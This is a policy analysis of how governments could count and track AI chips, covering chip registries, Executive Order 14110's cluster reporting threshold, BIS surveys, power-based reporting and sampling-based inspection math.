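Google's TPU and Nvidia's B300 would both enter a chip registry at the same point, when TSMC makes them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering "GPUs, TPUs, ASICs above a compute threshold" at manufacture, and recording where owners use the chips and for what declared purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such records to the accounting of nuclear material and rates registry systems as feasible in the near term.

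A factory registry misses chips made before it starts. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were already in use and that governments might be unable to find some of them. The problem is larger now, but the unregistered share of computing power would fall quickly once a registry began. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 45 million H100e at the end of 2026 and will add about 62 million in 2027. A registry that began in January 2027 would cover about 58% of all computing power within a year.

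The United States could not run such a registry alone, because TSMC's most important plants are in Taiwan and China has its own foundries. Shavit would therefore have a consortium of governments run it. For just the hyperscalers' chips, BIS could get much of the same information by extending its foundry report.

### Registration by owners

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which each owner, or the company running its data center, must tell a central regulator which AI chips it has and at which sites. Owners would have to declare chips even if they were never sold, and a sale would require an update. Google would have to declare the TPU in Ohio and every TPU v4 it still had from 2022. The paper estimates that a government could set this up in less than a year.

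An owner can leave chips off its declaration, and inspectors who sample from the declared list won't find them. A factory count provides a check, because the declarations should add up to roughly what the foundries shipped.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives another reason to aim for full coverage. A developer could try to avoid detection by training a model across many small sites, but that is less efficient than using one cluster and takes more chips. A registry makes avoiding detection this way harder only if it covers a large share of the world's chips, and one without TPUs and Trainiums would leave out about a quarter of the computing power.

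| Design | Who reports | B300 that Microsoft buys for Ohio | TPU v7 that Google keeps in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export registry | Exporter | No record | No record |
| Registry run through Nvidia and AMD | Chip seller | Record at Nvidia's sale | No record |
| Registry of all transfers | Producers, sellers and resellers | Record at Nvidia's sale, then at the server manufacturer's | Record when Broadcom delivers it |
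| Factory registry | Foundry, then each holder | Record at TSMC | Record at TSMC |
| Owner registry | Owner or data center operator | Record when Microsoft declares it | Record when Google declares it |
| Cluster report | Company that holds the cluster | Part of a total, if the cluster is large enough | Part of a total, if the cluster is large enough |

### Executive Order 14110 and its cluster threshold

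The only US requirement to report AI hardware regardless of who made it came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to include each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, according to a BIS proposal in the Federal Register (2024).

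The threshold was 10^20 operations per second. The order's interim definition also required the machines to be in a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. In September 2024, BIS proposed to raise the network speed to 300 gigabits and drop the single-site condition, which would have covered clusters spread over several linked buildings. BIS counted operations the way the export rules do and excluded sparsity, a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros.

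Neither version gave the bit length of an operation. At an H100's 8-bit speed, the threshold works out to:

10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,000 H100s

The same calculation gives about 77,000 Trainium2s, 22,000 TPU v7s, fewer than 20,000 Maia 200s or about 280,000 MTIA 200s. Developers have often trained large models with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes only half as fast. If BIS had meant 16-bit operations, the threshold would have been about 100,000 H100s or 150,000 Trainium2s.

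Amazon's New Carlisle campus would have exceeded the reporting threshold on either reading. Epoch AI's estimate of 714,000 Trainium2s there is about nine times the 8-bit threshold and nearly five times the 16-bit one. Even the low end of its range, 500,000 chips, is more than three times the 16-bit threshold. Amazon would have had to report the campus's total computing power. With 714,000 chips, that is about 9.3 × 10^20 operations per second, or 470,000 H100e.

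That report would have corrected Epoch AI's January estimate for New Carlisle, which was about 290,000 chips too high. It would have helped less to correct the larger error, the guess about how many Trainium2s were elsewhere. The roughly 370,000 chips outside the two known campuses could be in five clusters of 74,000 each, and none of those would need a report under the 8-bit reading.

The threshold would also have missed many chips that run models instead of training them. The largest Maia 200 cluster that Microsoft's network design supports has 6,144 chips and reaches only about a third of 10^20. Microsoft could install any number of such clusters without filing a report, unless BIS counted linked clusters as one. The phrase "for AI training" in the definition makes it even less clear whether chips built for inference would count.

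### What BIS collected and what it proposed

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful general-purpose models. Major AI developers and providers of computing power had responded by September, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If they answered fully, BIS has the only official figures on American clusters from that period, including any TPU clusters. Trainium2 was not yet on the market at the time. BIS must keep the answers confidential.

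The September 2024 proposal would have required a company to tell BIS by email every quarter whether it was acquiring or developing a cluster above the threshold, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A notification on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15, so BIS would have learned of a new campus before most of its chips arrived, and earlier than it could from any sales figure or foundry record.

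However, the proposal did not require BIS to ask about a cluster's chips, or even its location and computing power, although the order called for reports of location and computing power. The required topics were all about AI models: how a company trained them, who held their weights, how they performed in safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. BIS could have added questions. A figure for total computing power would have been enough to count H100e, but it would not have shown which chips were in the cluster.

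The proposal could also have produced several reports for one cluster. If Anthropic leased a large enough cluster of TPUs and ran it in another company's building, the cluster's owner, host and user might each have reported it. BIS could have matched the reports by location. For clusters abroad, the reporting duty would have covered American companies and their foreign branches, but it might not have covered subsidiaries set up under foreign law.

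The order (Federal Register, 2023) also directed the Commerce Department to set standards for the records that foreign resellers of American cloud services would keep on foreign customers, including names, means of payment and the IP addresses they used for access. Those records would have helped identify who was renting computing power, but not which chips those customers used.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters in September 2024. Large sites have since become far more common. The roughly 60 sites that Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026 will average about 200,000 H100e when complete, four times the 8-bit threshold.

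President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had made the proposal final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal that November. The legal power behind the survey came from the Defense Production Act, not the order. That 1950 law lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defense. The power doesn't depend on a sale or an export, so another administration could use it to ask about custom chips, as long as Congress keeps renewing that part of the act.

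### Bills on models and reports on power

The AI bills that members of Congress drafted in 2026 are mostly about models. A June draft focused on the developers of the most powerful models and did not directly cover most companies that deploy AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop a release. The SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act also center on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

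A regulator with such powers might ask how much computing went into a model, but the answer would reveal little about the developer's stock of chips. BIS's 2024 proposal set the reporting threshold for a training run at 10^26 operations. A cluster at the hardware threshold could do that in about 12 days at full speed, and a cluster a tenth the size would need about four months, but the reported total would be the same. Google would also report nothing for the TPUs that serve its search engine or that it rents to other companies.

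The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report mainly on their power, energy and water use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a registry of all data centers that draw more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. There may be thousands or tens of thousands of data centers that large, and many contain no AI chips.

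Power figures have an advantage over sales data because they cover every designer's chips in the same way. But a regulator cannot accurately convert them into computing power without also knowing which chips a site uses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and Microsoft's Maia 200 up to 750, so a megawatt that runs 1,000 H100s would run about 930 Maia 200s, whose combined peak speed would be about 2.4 times as high.

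### Objections to a central record

A registry raises the same trade-secret objection as foundry reports, and it would also reveal where each company was expanding. The law that BIS used for its 2024 survey prohibits disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense, but the information could still leak. A cluster report reveals less, because one total can cover several kinds of chips.

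Spies and saboteurs would also find a central list useful. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. Email seems a poor choice for such data, yet BIS's proposal relied on it, and Grunewald and Fist's draft would have companies email spreadsheets of serial numbers. A list of the largest clusters would add fairly little risk, since anyone can find most of them in satellite images. Recording which building holds each chip would add more, and a government that only wanted totals would not need that detail.

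*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes a related idea, chips that report their own locations. It warns that chips that "call home" would give hackers a new way in and might drive foreign customers to suppliers they trusted more. A registry that relied on companies' declarations would avoid the security problem, though foreign customers might still dislike it. CSIS also points out that a chip in Singapore could be running work for an American university or for a Chinese military contractor. Similarly, a registry of owners would not by itself show a regulator what Google's TPUs were being used for.

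The cost of registries and reporting looks small next to the price of the hardware. BIS expected its 2024 reporting proposal to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies had to report. CNAS estimated that its proposed registry and inspections would cost $10 million to $12 million a year, about 5% of BIS's 2023 budget. Convergence Analysis thought BIS would need more funding to enforce a registry, and expected foreign governments to object if the United States demanded reports on transfers between two foreign companies.

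The world has far too many AI chips to inspect them all, so CNAS and Shavit both rely on sampling. CNAS uses this formula, in which *S* is the number of chips on the list, *N* the number of missing chips that inspectors want to be able to detect, and *p* the confidence they want:

inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million chips were missing, inspecting 229 at random would give 90% confidence of finding at least one gap. With the same number missing from Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s, it would take about 320 inspections. CNAS suggests that owners could mail in the selected chips, so inspectors wouldn't have to visit every site. Data centers already replace far more chips than this because of ordinary failures.

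Shavit's inspections are more demanding because they look for evidence of a particular training run. In Shavit's example, the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within a month. Spread over 30 days, the run needs about 1,270 of those chips. Inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one person can check 1,000 a year, so the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

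The number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's computing power and falls in proportion to the size of the training run. For a run of 10^26 operations and the 45 million H100e expected by the end of 2026, the same method gives about 34,000 inspections a year, which would take 34 inspectors. The main obstacle is technical, because the scheme needs chips that regularly save traces of the model they are training, in a form their owner can't fake. As with location checks, Google would be building the feature into chips it owned.

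### Asking the owners

The government may not need a full registry to count custom chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) contrasts many small chip owners with "a smaller number of easily trackable hyperscalers", and proposes steering small customers toward renting instead of buying. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Until Google began selling TPUs, the companies that designed the four custom chips owned practically all of them, so BIS knows which companies to ask.

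A mandatory survey could remove most of the ambiguities in the companies' public statements. Amazon would have to say whether its 1.4 million "landed" chips were delivered or running, and on what date. Meta would have to break down its hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips by generation, and Microsoft would have to give a number for Maia. BIS could ask for the quantity of each model by country without asking for serial numbers, so a theft of the data would expose much less.

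The obvious weakness is that the companies would report the figures themselves. Large public companies have strong reasons not to lie to the government in writing, and they gain little from hiding chips while no rule limits how many they may own. A limit would give them more to gain. BIS could then compare their answers with TSMC's sales. If TSMC had sold 1.5 million chips of one model and the owners declared 1.4 million, BIS would need an explanation for the other 100,000, which might just be waiting for assembly.

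Sales and leases are making the list of owners longer. BIS could ask Google and Broadcom for the names of everyone they had sold or leased TPUs to, then survey those companies too. But each resale would add another company, and tracking them all would eventually require something close to the transfer registry that the survey was meant to avoid.
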